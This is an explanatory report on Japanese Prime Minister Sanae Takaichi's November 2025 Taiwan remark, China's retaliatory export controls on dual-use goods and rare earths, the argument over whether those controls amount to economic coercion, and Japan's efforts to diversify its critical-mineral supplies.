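# Sanae Takaichi on AI, technology competition with China and economic coercion

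## Takaichi, her remark on Taiwan and the break with China

Sanae Takaichi has been prime minister of Japan since 21 October 2025 and is the first woman to hold the office. She leads the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Her mentor was Shinzo Abe, the country's longest-serving prime minister. She was minister for economic security from 2022 to 2024, and as prime minister she has continued to treat supply chains, semiconductors and artificial intelligence as matters of national security. In a snap election on 8 February 2026, the LDP won at least 316 seats in the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and her coalition won more than two thirds of the chamber.

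Takaichi has been in a dispute with China, Japan's biggest trading partner, for most of her time in office. It began on 7 November 2025, when she told a parliamentary committee that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China demanded that she retract the remark, but she refused. China later restricted exports of dual-use goods and critical minerals to Japan.

Economic security, the field of her old ministry, means protecting a country from harm done through trade, investment, technology or supply chains. A government concerned with it considers what would happen if a supplier stopped delivering, as well as what that supplier charges. It can use export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require exporters to get a licence first. Many of these controls cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and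 military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or for missiles. Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The "heavy" ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, are the hardest to replace.

### Her views before she became prime minister

As minister, Takaichi also held the science and technology portfolio, which included the Cabinet Office's work on AI strategy, though the industry and communications ministries ran much of AI policy. She had set out her economic programme before taking the post, in a book from around 2021 called *Toward a Beautiful, Strong, and Growing Nation*. SemiVision Research's *Viewing Japan's Semiconductor Strategy Through Takaichi's Lens of Economic Security* summarised the book for readers in the chip industry.

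By that account, she argued that Japan had built its economy for a calm, globalised world that no longer existed. Rivalry between the United States and China had hardened, states had begun to use supply chains as weapons, and the risk of technology leaking abroad had grown. Without rejecting free trade, she wanted Japan to avoid depending on a single source for anything it needed to survive, and to keep critical stages of production at home. She thought Japan had been naive about technology leaks, especially through hostile takeovers, and called for stricter screening of foreign investment, export controls on sensitive technology and clear criteria for what counts as dual-use. She also asked for national reserves of rare earths, energy, medicines and food.

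SemiVision's summary, written by an admirer, is weaker evidence than the book itself, and some of its phrasing may come more from the policy language of 2026 than from Takaichi. Its list of the sectors she wanted the state to treat as national assets includes semiconductors, energy, food, communications and an unspecified group of advanced technologies, but does not name AI.

In a 2021 interview, Takaichi said of a Taiwan emergency, "It would also be a threat to Japan", and added that Japan would quite possibly have to exercise its right of self-defence. Philip Shetler-Jones quotes the interview in *Japan's Stance on Taiwan's Security is Good for the Status Quo*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. In September 2024, during her second campaign for the LDP leadership, she suggested that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could meet the legal threshold for Japan to use force,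 according to *Takaichi 101*, an analysis of the crisis on the American foreign-policy site Responsible Statecraft. In April 2025 she visited Taiwan and met its president, Lai Ching-te. She had therefore already raised the idea that caused the crisis as a candidate, and at least one opposition politician had taken note of it.

### The legal test of 2015

Article 9 of Japan's constitution forbids the use of force to settle international disputes. For decades governments read it as allowing the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, to fight only if someone attacked Japan itself. In September 2015 Abe's government passed security legislation that added a limited right of collective self-defence, the right to use force when another country is under attack.

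Japanese law sets a high threshold for using force when another country is attacked. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Japan's Security Policy*, an armed attack on a foreign country "in a close relationship with Japan" must threaten Japan's survival and pose a clear danger of overturning its people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The law calls this a survival-threatening situation. Even then, Japan may use force only if no other appropriate means exists, and only to the minimum extent necessary. The Defense Ministry's *Defense of Japan 2020* explains that the prime minister gives the order to the SDF and in principle needs the Diet's approval beforehand. Responsible Statecraft recalls that during the 2015 debates the government also gave an assurance that the SDF would act only to defend Japan and would not go overseas to fight in the country under attack.

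The law does not clearly cover an attack on Taiwan. Japan has not recognised Taiwan as a sovereign state since 1972, when Tokyo established relations with Beijing, so most Japanese security experts thought that an attack on Taiwan alone would not satisfy the law. They thought it would apply if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan, the United States intervened, Chinese forces fired on American ones, and that attack on Japan's ally put Japan's own survival in danger.

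Prime ministers generally did not spell this out. Tying the law to particular examples in parliament may limit a government's choices in a real crisis and provoke China for no gain. This reticence, usually called strategic ambiguity, was never complete. Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Draws Ire of China over Taiwan* (2025) lists the exceptions: Abe, while in office, spoke of sending minesweepers to the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2017 his defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, cited a North Korean missile launch towards the American territory of Guam. Taro Aso spoke of Taiwan in July 2021, when he was deputy prime minister, but he did so at a party gathering. Abe said that a Taiwan contingency is a Japanese contingency only after he had resigned. His successors Yoshihide Suga and Fumio Kishida kept to the formula that the government would make a comprehensive judgement and had no specific country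 in mind.

### The exchange of 7 November 2025

Katsuya Okada, a former foreign minister and a member of the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the main opposition party, asked the question at Takaichi's first appearance as prime minister before the lower house's Budget Committee. According to Responsible Statecraft, he first had the government's chief legal adviser, and then Takaichi, confirm the limits that the Abe government had accepted in 2015. He then brought up her 2024 statement and asked how a blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival when Japanese ships could sail around the closed waters and food and energy would still arrive.

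Takaichi replied that American forces might come to break the blockade and that an armed clash might follow. Okada objected that she was stretching the law. She answered that a government has to think about the worst case, and said China might try to bring Taiwan under its control by closing sea lanes, using force or spreading disinformation. She then made the remark that set off the crisis: "If there are battleships and the use of force ..." (The Independent's translation).

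English versions of this sentence differ, with Shetler-Jones using "it would be" and others using "could". The Japanese was *nariuru*, "can become", so "could" is accurate, although the phrase before it, "no matter how you think about it", makes the possibility sound almost certain. She also said that any judgement would depend on what had actually happened, and that a line of civilian ships around Taiwan would not be enough to meet the legal threshold. Overall, she told the committee that a war at sea over Taiwan could meet that threshold, but she did not say that Japan would fight.

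As far as the documents show, Takaichi's answer was not a planned signal. Officials had drafted a reply in which the prime minister would decline to discuss hypothetical questions about Taiwan, and it contained no examples. Kiyomi Tsujimoto, an opposition member of the upper house, published the papers in December, and Jiji Press' *Takaichi's Taiwan Remark Not Included in Prepared Documents* describes them. Okada had also told the government in advance that he would object to a prime minister talking casually about the subject. Jiji Press' *Taiwan Remarks Merely Response to Question* reports that Takaichi told the opposition leader Yoshihiko Noda on 26 November, "I answered as much as I could to what was asked", an explanation broadly consistent with the papers.

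### Did she change Japan's policy?

Takaichi has said throughout that her remark did not change the government's position. On 10 November she told the same committee that it followed "the government's conventional position" and that she would not retract it, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Declines to Withdraw Remark over Taiwan Contingency* (2025). In the same session she promised to stop naming specific scenarios. The cabinet backed her on 25 November in a written statement, saying it would judge any such situation objectively, using all available information, and saw no need to review its position.

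Several observers agree with her on the substance. A columnist in The Japan Times' *Takaichi and a shift in 'strategic ambiguity' over Taiwan* (2025) argued that she had stated the obvious: if a war over Taiwan could never threaten Japan's survival, there would have been little point in writing the concept into law. The columnist also thought enough ambiguity remained, because she had not said what the SDF would do. The German Marshall Fund's commentary *Japan's Takaichi Stands Firm on Taiwan* calls the content of her remark "neither new nor surprising". Adam Liff, a scholar of East Asian politics at Indiana University, told Michigan Public in *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025) that Japan was "pretty unlikely" to give up its ambiguity.

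Okada disagreed, warning in Jiji Press' *CDP's Okada Says PM's Taiwan Remark Could Be Path Leading to War* (2025) that such things "should not be said lightly". Officials in Tokyo worried that she had revealed how Japan might respond and might have narrowed the government's options in a real emergency. Critics also pointed to precedent, and Malay Mail (2025) reported that no sitting leader had previously specified what kind of conflict could justify military action under the 2015 law. That broad claim is wrong, because Abe named the Strait of Hormuz while prime minister, but Takaichi was the first prime minister to name Taiwan.

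Responsible Statecraft makes the more exact criticism that Takaichi's final sentence did not mention an attack on American forces, so anyone who reads it alone can conclude that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would be sufficient by itself. This would have been a real change, since the conventional view required an attack on an ally. But a few minutes earlier she had described American forces coming to Taiwan's aid and a clash following from it, which counts against that reading. In December 2025 an opposition member asked her in the upper house whether Taiwan could itself be the country under attack. She replied that there was only a very limited possibility of any country other than the United States meeting the conditions, according to The Standard's *Japan PM says survival threat triggering joint defense unlikely beyond US*. She still declined to rule Taiwan out, saying that the government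 does not decide such cases in advance.

The law has not changed, and most probably neither has the government's reading of it. Takaichi did break her predecessors' habit of avoiding specific cases, and her promise to avoid them in future strongly suggests that she accepted this. Shetler-Jones, who welcomed the remark as a warning to an overconfident Beijing, similarly writes that she "has not changed the message, but she has turned up the volume". How forcefully she speaks matters because, as prime minister, she would give the order.

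### Why Beijing objected

The distinction between law and habit matters little to the Chinese government. It regards Taiwan as part of China, and therefore any foreign use of force there as an attack on China, whatever conditions Japanese law sets. On 10 November the Chinese foreign ministry accused Takaichi of "suggesting the possibility of military intervention in the Taiwan Strait" and of breaking earlier Japanese commitments. An article in China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, places the remark in a longer history in which Japan once confined itself to its own defence, Abe then "forced" the 2015 legislation through the Diet, and Takaichi has now applied it to Taiwan. Japan ruled the island as a colony from 1895 to 1945, which makes the prospect of Japanese forces there especially offensive in China.

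Shetler-Jones thinks that Chinese spokesmen misdescribed Takaichi's scenario, in which the United States would already be at war with China and Japan would be supporting an ally. He is right about the scenario, but Beijing considers American intervention illegitimate too, so the correction does little to answer its complaint. Takaichi's personal history also played a part in China's response. The Japan Institute of International Affairs analysis *Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's Remarks and Japan–China–Taiwan Relations* (2026) attributes the hardness of that response partly to relations across the Taiwan Strait and points to her close ties with Lai and his Democratic Progressive Party. A week before the remark, she had met Lin Hsin-i, a senior adviser to Lai, at a regional summit in South Korea and posted about it online, and China had protested.

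### From the demand for a retraction to the Shenzhen summit

Within a day, Xue Jian, China's consul general in Osaka, wrote on X that there was no choice but to cut off the "dirty neck" that had thrust itself forward. He deleted the post after Japan protested. Hitoshi Tanaka, a former deputy foreign minister of Japan, had recommended that Takaichi withdraw her words and apologise, but Responsible Statecraft judged that the threat of beheading had made this politically difficult if not impossible. On 14 November China advised its citizens against travelling to Japan. Later that month its ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, wrote to the secretary-general that Japanese military intervention would be an act of aggression and that China would defend itself.

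Takaichi then looked for common ground in the joint communiqué of 1972, in which Japan says that it "fully understands and respects" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. The wording stops short of agreement, which has allowed both governments to accept it for half a century. On 3 December 2025 she told parliament that Japan's basic position on Taiwan was unchanged from the communiqué. Mothership's *PM Takaichi says Japan's position on Taiwan has not changed* (2025) reported this as a softening. Beijing did not accept her statement. China Daily's *Diet 'talk show' belies Takaichi's intentions* (2025) relays the foreign ministry's reply that reports that she had affirmed respect for China's position were "inaccurate", since she had only said that Japan's stance was the same as before. Her general statement also did not retract the sentence of 7 November, which China wanted withdrawn.

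Responsible Statecraft had suggested that Takaichi go further and declare that Japan does not support Taiwanese independence, as Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi told the Chinese president orally in 1998. She has instead kept to the 1972 wording.

Japanese politicians had little contact with Chinese officials in 2026. In June Gaku Hashimoto, a member of the lower house, spent about an hour with Hua Chunying, a Chinese vice foreign minister, during a trade delegation's visit. He was the first member of the Diet to meet a senior Chinese official since the crisis began. The two foreign ministers, Toshimitsu Motegi and Wang Yi, exchanged a few words without interpreters at a meeting in the Philippines in July, on the same day that a Chinese spokesperson said Wang had no plans to meet the Japanese side. In September Takeshi Iwaya, who had been foreign minister until Takaichi took office, visited China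 and proposed that the two governments reaffirm the 1972 communiqué. Wang rejected the proposal, which is not surprising because Japan was offering roughly what China had found insufficient the previous December.

Takaichi went to China on 18 November 2026 for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, her first visit since the remark. She shook hands with President Xi Jinping twice, the second time for about ten seconds, but they held no talks. She said afterwards that she had thanked him both times, but he did not appear to answer, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*. Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026) reports that she was received without the music or flowers that other leaders were given and seated near the end of the table, though her chief cabinet secretary,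 Minoru Kihara, denied that there had been a snub.

At her closing press conference, a reporter asked whether Japan would intervene in a conflict over Taiwan. Takaichi declined to answer a hypothetical question, as her officials had advised her to do a year earlier, and said there had been "no change whatsoever" in the 1972 position. She also called for more communication with China "precisely because there are pending issues and challenges between us", repeating almost word for word what she had said in December 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Ends APEC Summit without Talks with China's Xi* (2026) found no clear path to better relations. As of early December 2026, Takaichi had not withdrawn her remark on Taiwan, and China's restrictions on exports to Japan remained in place.

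## What economic coercion means and whether China's measures fit

In her policy speech to the Diet on 20 February 2026, Takaichi defined economic coercion as attempts to use "control over upstream materials in global supply chains" to make other countries "comply with certain claims" (*Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 221st Session*, 2026, official translation). Upstream materials are the ores, metals and chemicals that production starts with. She was referring to those that the world depends on and that manufacturers use widely in commercial products.

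At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, defined coercion more broadly, as exploiting economic vulnerabilities and dependencies to undermine the policies of G7 members and partners. That would cover a country that stops buying its neighbour's fish as well as one that stops selling it metals, whereas Takaichi's wording covers only the seller. Her finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, came closer to Takaichi's wording at a briefing in January, when she described a G7 consensus against "securing monopolistic positions through non-market means" and using them as a weapon (quoted in Li, 2026, *Japan Works to Diversify Critical Mineral Supplies in Face of China Curbs*). Katayama also objected to how the supplier had gained its position, which Takaichi did not mention.

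### Whom she accused

Neither Takaichi's definition nor the G7's names a country. She named China later in the speech, in a section on diplomacy, when she accused it of trying to change the status quo "by force or coercion" in the East and South China Seas. That complaint concerns disputed waters rather than minerals.

News reports can blur this distinction. When she called the election on 19 January, Takaichi had used nearly the same definition right after a sentence about Chinese military exercises near Taiwan (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*, 2026). The Star's *'It's confirmed, we are going for it'* (2026) noted that she had not explicitly referred to China, but Jiji Press' *Takaichi Announces 2-Year Consumption Tax Elimination for Foods* reported that she had "slammed China's tightened controls on rare earth exports". Jiji was surely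 right that she meant China.

She was probably reticent for diplomatic reasons, since in the February speech she also promised to work for a "constructive and stable" relationship with Beijing. Others in Tokyo have been less careful. In August an outside expert on a government security panel called for an economy that could repel economic coercion "by China and others", according to the Cabinet Secretariat's Japanese-language minutes of the panel's third meeting (2026).

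Takaichi has spoken more directly about the Chinese measures. On 5 January she told reporters that Japan had "not closed the door" to dialogue, according to DW. China announced its export ban the next day. In an interview broadcast on 11 January she called the ban "unacceptable" and a departure from international practice because it applied only to Japan. Her industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, had already made the same complaint in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), where he said that Japan had asked China to withdraw the ban. On 19 January she told Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, that the government would raise the matter with China together with like-minded countries, according to Jiji Press' *Govt., Keidanren to Boost Supply Chains for Critical Goods* (2026).

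Her objection that the ban singles out Japan is weaker than the charge of coercion, because governments often write export rules for particular countries, as the United States has done for advanced chips sold to China.

### How the measures work

On 6 January, China's Ministry of Commerce forbade exporters to supply any dual-use item to Japanese military users, for military purposes, or for any other use that could strengthen Japan's military capabilities (MOFCOM, 2026). Companies in other countries are also liable if they pass Chinese dual-use goods on to Japan in breach of the ban. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, said the wording was vague enough to let China stop goods "even if they were for civil use", but that whether it would do so was a separate question (NTU, *China slaps export controls on Japan military for Taiwan remarks*, 2026).

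The ministry then began to name organisations on two lists. Those on the control list may not receive Chinese dual-use items for any purpose. MOFCOM (2026) explained in February that exporters need an individual licence to supply an organisation on the watch list. To apply, they must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not add to Japan's military strength. The usual time limit for reviewing applications does not apply, so officials can delay a civilian shipment indefinitely without refusing it. Organisations on the watch list can apply to be removed once they have cooperated with the ministry's review as the law requires, and the ministry may remove them if its checks support the application.

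Most of the organisations on the control list are defence contractors and military institutions, but the February list, which ChemRadar (2026) reproduces, also includes Japan's space agency, JAXA. Subaru, which is on the watch list, builds military helicopters as well as cars.

The table lists the main measures since the remark on Taiwan. The announcement numbers come from Jiang and Xiong (2026), two lawyers writing on the January and February rules; Thomson Reuters' *China adds japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026); and The Next Web's *China put a 99.2% duty on a chemical chip fabs need* (2026).

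| Date | Measure | Legal form | Those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Advice against travel to Japan; halt to seafood imports | Travel advice; import restriction | Tourism, airlines, fisheries |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on dual-use items that could aid Japan's military | Export Control Law and dual-use regulations (Announcement No. 1) | Any Japanese user, depending on the use |
| 24 February 2026 | 20 organisations on the control list, 20 on the watch list | Same laws (Nos. 11 and 12) | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries Shipbuilding, JAXA; Subaru |
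| 29 June 2026 | 20 more on each list | Same laws (Nos. 27 and 28) | National Institute for Defense Studies; Mitsui E&S |
| 8 September 2026 | Cash deposits of 80.8% to 99.2% on dichlorosilane | Anti-dumping regulations (No. 37) | Shin-Etsu Chemical, Denal Silane and other exporters |

China has also slowed exports of rare earths and tungsten through its licensing system, apparently without a formal announcement. On 7 January, China Daily quoted an unnamed source who said the government was considering stricter licence reviews for some rare earths because of Takaichi's remark and her refusal to retract it. Asia News Network carried the article as *China considering tightening exports of certain rare earths to Japan* (2026).

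### China's case

Chinese officials reject the word coercion. In answer to Takaichi, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian called the accusation groundless on 15 January and described export control as a widely accepted practice meant to protect peace and prevent proliferation (China Daily, *MOC: China's export control to Japan legitimate, reasonable, lawful*, 2026). On this account, China is using its own laws to keep its materials out of the weapons of a country that is rearming. The ministry accuses Japan of "remilitarization" and of seeking nuclear weapons, and in June MOFCOM (2026) added that Japan had deployed offensive weapons and launched offensive missiles overseas.

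The ministry also says ordinary trade is safe. Another spokesperson, He Yadong, promised on 8 January that "civilian use will not be affected", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

Part of China's justification is reasonable. Takaichi had said that a war over Taiwan could meet the legal test for Japan to use force, which gives China an ordinary security reason to stop supplying Japan's armed forces. She is also strengthening Japan's military and loosening its rules on arms exports. The claim about nuclear weapons is much weaker, and the ministry offered no evidence for it when it announced the lists.

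### Control, demand and harm

Takaichi has not formally argued that China's measures are coercive. They fit her definition only if China controls a material that Japan needs and uses that control to press a political demand. The harm must also reach commercial users, since otherwise China could fairly describe the measures as a military embargo.

China has almost complete control over the heavy rare earths. The Nomura Research Institute (NRI), a Japanese consultancy, puts Japan's dependence on China for dysprosium and terbium at nearly 100 per cent. China has less control over tungsten, a hard metal used in cutting tools, because large Japanese processors such as Sumitomo Electric and Mitsubishi Materials have replaced some Chinese supplies with scrap.

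Most of the evidence of a political demand comes from Chinese officials. The commerce ministry began its explanation of the January ban with Takaichi's remark, and He Yongqian said that China's measures "stem from erroneous remarks and actions by Takaichi". A year after the remark, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Japan's most pressing task was to "correct its erroneous words and deeds on the Taiwan question", according to Global Times' *Japan still going in circles, failing to correct mistakes, Chinese FM says* (2026). China has not publicly offered to lift the controls in return for a retraction, and its stated reasons have shifted towards Japan's rearmament. But a retraction would not reduce Japan's arsenal, so controls meant only to limit Japanese military power would not depend on whether Takaichi retracted her remark.

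The trade figures are the best test of whether the harm reaches beyond the military. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to Chinese customs data in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations one year after Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (Johnson and Yoshida, The Japan Times, 6 November 2026). Yttrium is used in LED screens and chipmaking equipment. Exports of dysprosium and terbium, used in electric car magnets, have virtually stopped. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reported in June that China had last sent either metal to Japan in October 2025, so shipments ended around the time of the remark and before the January ban.

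Japanese import statistics differ slightly. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent less than a year earlier, and none of it came from China in January, February, May or June (Global Times, *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China*, 2026). These figures imply that some Chinese material arrived in March and April. Different product categories or shipping times may explain the mismatch, but both sets of figures show a very steep fall.

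The figures for finished magnets are harder to reconcile with a purely military embargo, because carmakers and appliance makers use these magnets in motors. China's magnet exports to Japan fell by 35 per cent between April and May. In July they were 111 tonnes, 52.2 per cent less than a year before, while China's magnet exports worldwide fell by only 3.6 per cent, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. A general shortage would not produce such a gap. Exports of tungsten carbide, which factories use to machine car parts, were zero for the sixth month in a row.

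Other figures support China's account. *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, a Kyodo report in Japan Today, found that the halted items were mainly ones linked to the defence industry, such as molybdenum powder for missile components. Exports of germanium and graphite hardly changed. Light rare earths, which are not under Chinese export controls, also kept flowing, and The Straits Times judged that the restrictions fell well short of a blanket ban. China seems to have chosen materials with military uses but restricted them far more broadly than a military embargo would require. Civilian users have suffered despite the promise that they would not.

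Yang Hangjun, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, had predicted this in January. He wrote for China's state broadcaster CGTN that the controls would "inevitably affect the core arteries of Japan's economy", and he expected ordinary consumers to suffer for what their politicians had said. This is his personal opinion, but it is much closer to Takaichi's definition of economic coercion than to the ministry's assurances.

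### The controls of April 2025

Some of the damage to Japanese industry came before Takaichi's remark. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, in response to President Trump's tariffs. *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, says that Nissan reported supply disruptions and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car. Akazawa described the effects of the controls as serious and said that some companies had to adjust production. These controls cannot have been a response to Takaichi, who was not yet prime minister.

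The earlier controls also affect comparisons between 2025 and 2026. China sent Japan 887 tonnes of yttrium over nine months, and it already required licences during about six of those months. It is therefore hard to attribute the further 98 per cent fall to the April 2025 licensing system alone.

### Seafood, travel and dichlorosilane

China's measures on travel and seafood fit Takaichi's definition badly, because China acted as a customer and did not use control over an upstream material. In November 2025 it advised its citizens against visiting Japan, and fewer Chinese visitors came and airlines cut flights. It also again halted imports of Japanese seafood, which it had first banned in 2023 over the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Both 2025 measures could count as coercion under the G7's wording if their purpose was to change Japan's position on Taiwan, and their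 timing, within weeks of the remark, suggests that it was. The case is clearer for the travel advice, because China had an older dispute with Japan over seafood safety.

On 7 January 2026, one day after the export ban, China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to lay thin films on logic and memory chips. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure kind. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal price at home, and international trade rules allow a government to impose duties against it when it injures a domestic industry. Chinese producers said the price of the Japanese gas had fallen by 31 per cent from 2022 to 2024 while imports grew, according to CGTN's *China opens anti-dumping probe into imported Japanese dichlorosilane* (2026).

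Since 8 September, importers of Japanese dichlorosilane have had to leave cash deposits with Chinese customs, pending a final ruling. Xinhua's *China imposes provisional anti-dumping measures on Japanese dichlorosilane* (2026) gives rates from 80.8 to 99.2 per cent, depending on the company. Japan protested, according to Chan and Yamaguchi's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026).

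An export control denies Japan a material, while this duty makes a Japanese material more expensive for Chinese chipmakers and reduces Japanese producers' sales. That difference weakens The Next Web's argument that China had achieved the same result as an export control by a route that is legitimate under world trade rules and draws less attention. Prices also began falling well before the remark. The timing is suspicious, but falling prices alone prove neither dumping nor coercion. The final ruling will be informative only if the ministry publishes how it calculated the dumping margins.

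### Forecast and actual losses

Yang reports that NRI forecast that restrictions on dual-use exports would cost Japan about 660 billion yen ($4.2 billion), or 0.11 per cent of real GDP, if they lasted three months, and 2.6 trillion yen, or 0.43 per cent, if they lasted a year. The restrictions had lasted eleven months by December 2026, but there appears to be no comparable estimate of Japan's actual losses.

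The available evidence comes from companies. Many drew on stockpiles at first, which delayed the damage. *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reports that by July, corporate filings suggested the shortage of critical minerals was starting to affect the broader economy. An analyst at JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, told Johnson and Yoshida that unpredictable licensing had made it hard for firms to secure stable supplies.

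Even so, few companies are leaving China. In an October survey by PwC Japan, 49 per cent of respondents planned to keep their operations there unchanged, up from 39 per cent a year earlier, and the share considering a move fell from 26 to 23 per cent. The JETRO analyst explained that companies that left would lose customers to foreign rivals, so their decision to stay does not show that the restrictions are harmless.

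### Has the pressure worked?

China has not obtained a retraction. In January Mikitaka Masuyama, dean of Japan's National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, warned that Beijing might want to show voters that supporting a hawkish leader could be painful. Three weeks later voters gave Takaichi a landslide election victory, although that does not prove that Chinese pressure helped her. Her one early concession, the promise to stop naming specific scenarios, came on 10 November 2025, before the travel advice and all the trade measures, so economic pressure cannot explain it.

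Rumi Aoyama, a China specialist at Waseda University, thinks Beijing also wanted to restrain Japan's defence plans. She told Johnson and Yoshida that China's economic pressure had "yielded little success". Japan is due to revise its three main security documents by the end of 2026, almost certainly with a large increase in defence spending.

The pressure has nevertheless been costly enough to prompt calls for a settlement. Masayoshi Matsumoto, the head of Sumitomo Electric, said in June that if the situation continued, "we need to have talks with the Chinese government". In October the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States to urge China to ease its curbs, because yttrium might run short. The Chinese foreign ministry defended the controls in response, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

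Beijing may also have had other governments in mind. CSIS called the January restrictions a "warning shot" to countries that might show more solidarity with Taiwan, many of which also depend on Chinese rare earths. In *China Tightens Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*, a Japanese-language note for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Saito (2026) observed that China seemed to choose measures that would not further destabilise its own economy. China might find such a warning attractive because rare earths earn it little export income, so restricting them could hurt Japan badly at a small cost to itself.

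It is hard to tell whether the warning has worked, because nobody can count the statements foreign leaders decided not to make. The warning could also weaken China's position over time. Ke Long, an economist at the Tokyo Foundation, told Johnson and Yoshida that the restrictions could speed up Japan's efforts to depend less on Chinese supplies.

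## Strategic autonomy: reducing dependence on China

In Japanese policy, strategic autonomy means not depending on any one country for essential goods. In her February 2026 speech to the Diet, Takaichi said Japan would work with like-minded countries to build supply chains "free of reliance on specific countries". She gave the reason in Hanoi on 2 May, saying that countries bound together by trade need the "freedom to decide for themselves". A government that fears losing a vital import may give up a policy it would otherwise pursue.

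Takaichi has not set self-sufficiency as a goal, and most of her proposals rely on foreign mines, foreign refineries and other governments' money. She has not called for a general break with China either. Under this policy, a Japanese carmaker could keep its factories and customers in China as long as it could get the metals for its motors elsewhere. The policy also covers goods that do not come from China. When Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Takaichi treated Asia's reliance on Gulf oil as the same kind of problem and offered neighbouring countries loans to buy fuel.

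### What Japan did after 2010

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for a time. CSIS considers this the closest precedent for China's 2026 controls because both arose from a dispute over sovereignty, whereas most of China's recent mineral controls were responses to American trade measures.

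In 2011 Japan invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld. Lynas has since added plants in Malaysia and the United States. Japan often makes such investments through the Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC), a state agency that finances mines and manages mineral stockpiles. In return, the project must reserve part of its output for Japanese companies, usually in proportion to the Japanese stake.

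The results have been modest. In 2024 Japan still bought 63 per cent of its imported rare earth metals from China, more than 5.2 million kilograms, and another 32 per cent from Vietnam. These figures understate what the Australian investment achieved, because they cover only metals and Lynas mainly sells oxides, which come from an earlier stage of processing. But they also combine light and heavy rare earths by weight, which hides Japan's near-total dependence on China for the heavy ones. CSIS calls the claim that Japan has freed its supply chains from this risk "misguided".

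Vietnam does less to reduce Japan's dependence on China than its share of Japan's rare earth supply suggests. Its Dong Pao deposit, where the Japanese trading houses Toyota Tsusho and Sojitz have a joint venture, is one of the world's largest, but the mine has never reached steady production. In 2022 Vietnam produced 3,800 tonnes of rare earth oxides, and China imported all of it for processing. Shin-Etsu Chemical spent $117 million on a refinery and a magnet plant in the port city of Hai Phong between 2013 and 2017, but CSIS could not establish whether the refinery depends on Chinese raw material. Trade statistics generally record the last country to process a metal, so some of Japan's "Vietnamese" supply may begin in China. Vietnam has banned exports of unprocessed rare earths since January 2026, which could encourage more refining there, though new refineries would take years to build.

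### The argument about low prices

In Hanoi, Takaichi announced a revision of the Free and Open Indo-Pacific (FOIP), the foreign-policy programme that Abe launched in 2016. She argued in *Foreign Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae* that excessive dependence on one country for critical goods "often arises from unduly low prices". She concluded that fair competition has to take account of "factors other than price", and that governments should strengthen trade rules against economic coercion and practices that distort markets. She did not name China or list the other factors.

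Suppose a Chinese refiner sells a metal for $60 a kilogram, and a new Australian refiner would need $90 to cover its costs. Every manufacturer buys the cheaper metal, so the Australian refinery never opens and the manufacturers' country has only one supplier. Each company has made a sensible choice, but the price it pays doesn't reflect the damage that the whole economy would suffer if that supplier stopped selling.

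A government could close the gap by paying the Australian refiner the missing $30, a price-gap subsidy funded by taxpayers. It could also set a minimum price of $90 for imports, a price floor that manufacturers would pay for. A third option is to require companies to buy some of their supply outside China, whatever the price.

This is a good explanation of why companies left to themselves buy too little protection. The word "unduly" is harder to defend, because Takaichi offered no evidence in the speech that the prices were unfair. State support may keep Chinese refiners' prices low, but so may their decades of experience and huge scale. Trade rules might eventually correct the price if subsidies are the main cause, but if China is better at refining, Japan would have to keep paying extra for as long as it wanted a second supplier.

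The cost would fall heavily on Japan's own industries. A Japanese motor maker that paid the floor price would compete with Chinese firms that did not. In their June declaration on critical minerals, G7 leaders acknowledged the problem and called for any such measures to take account of competitiveness, public finances and the industries that use the metals (G7, 2026).

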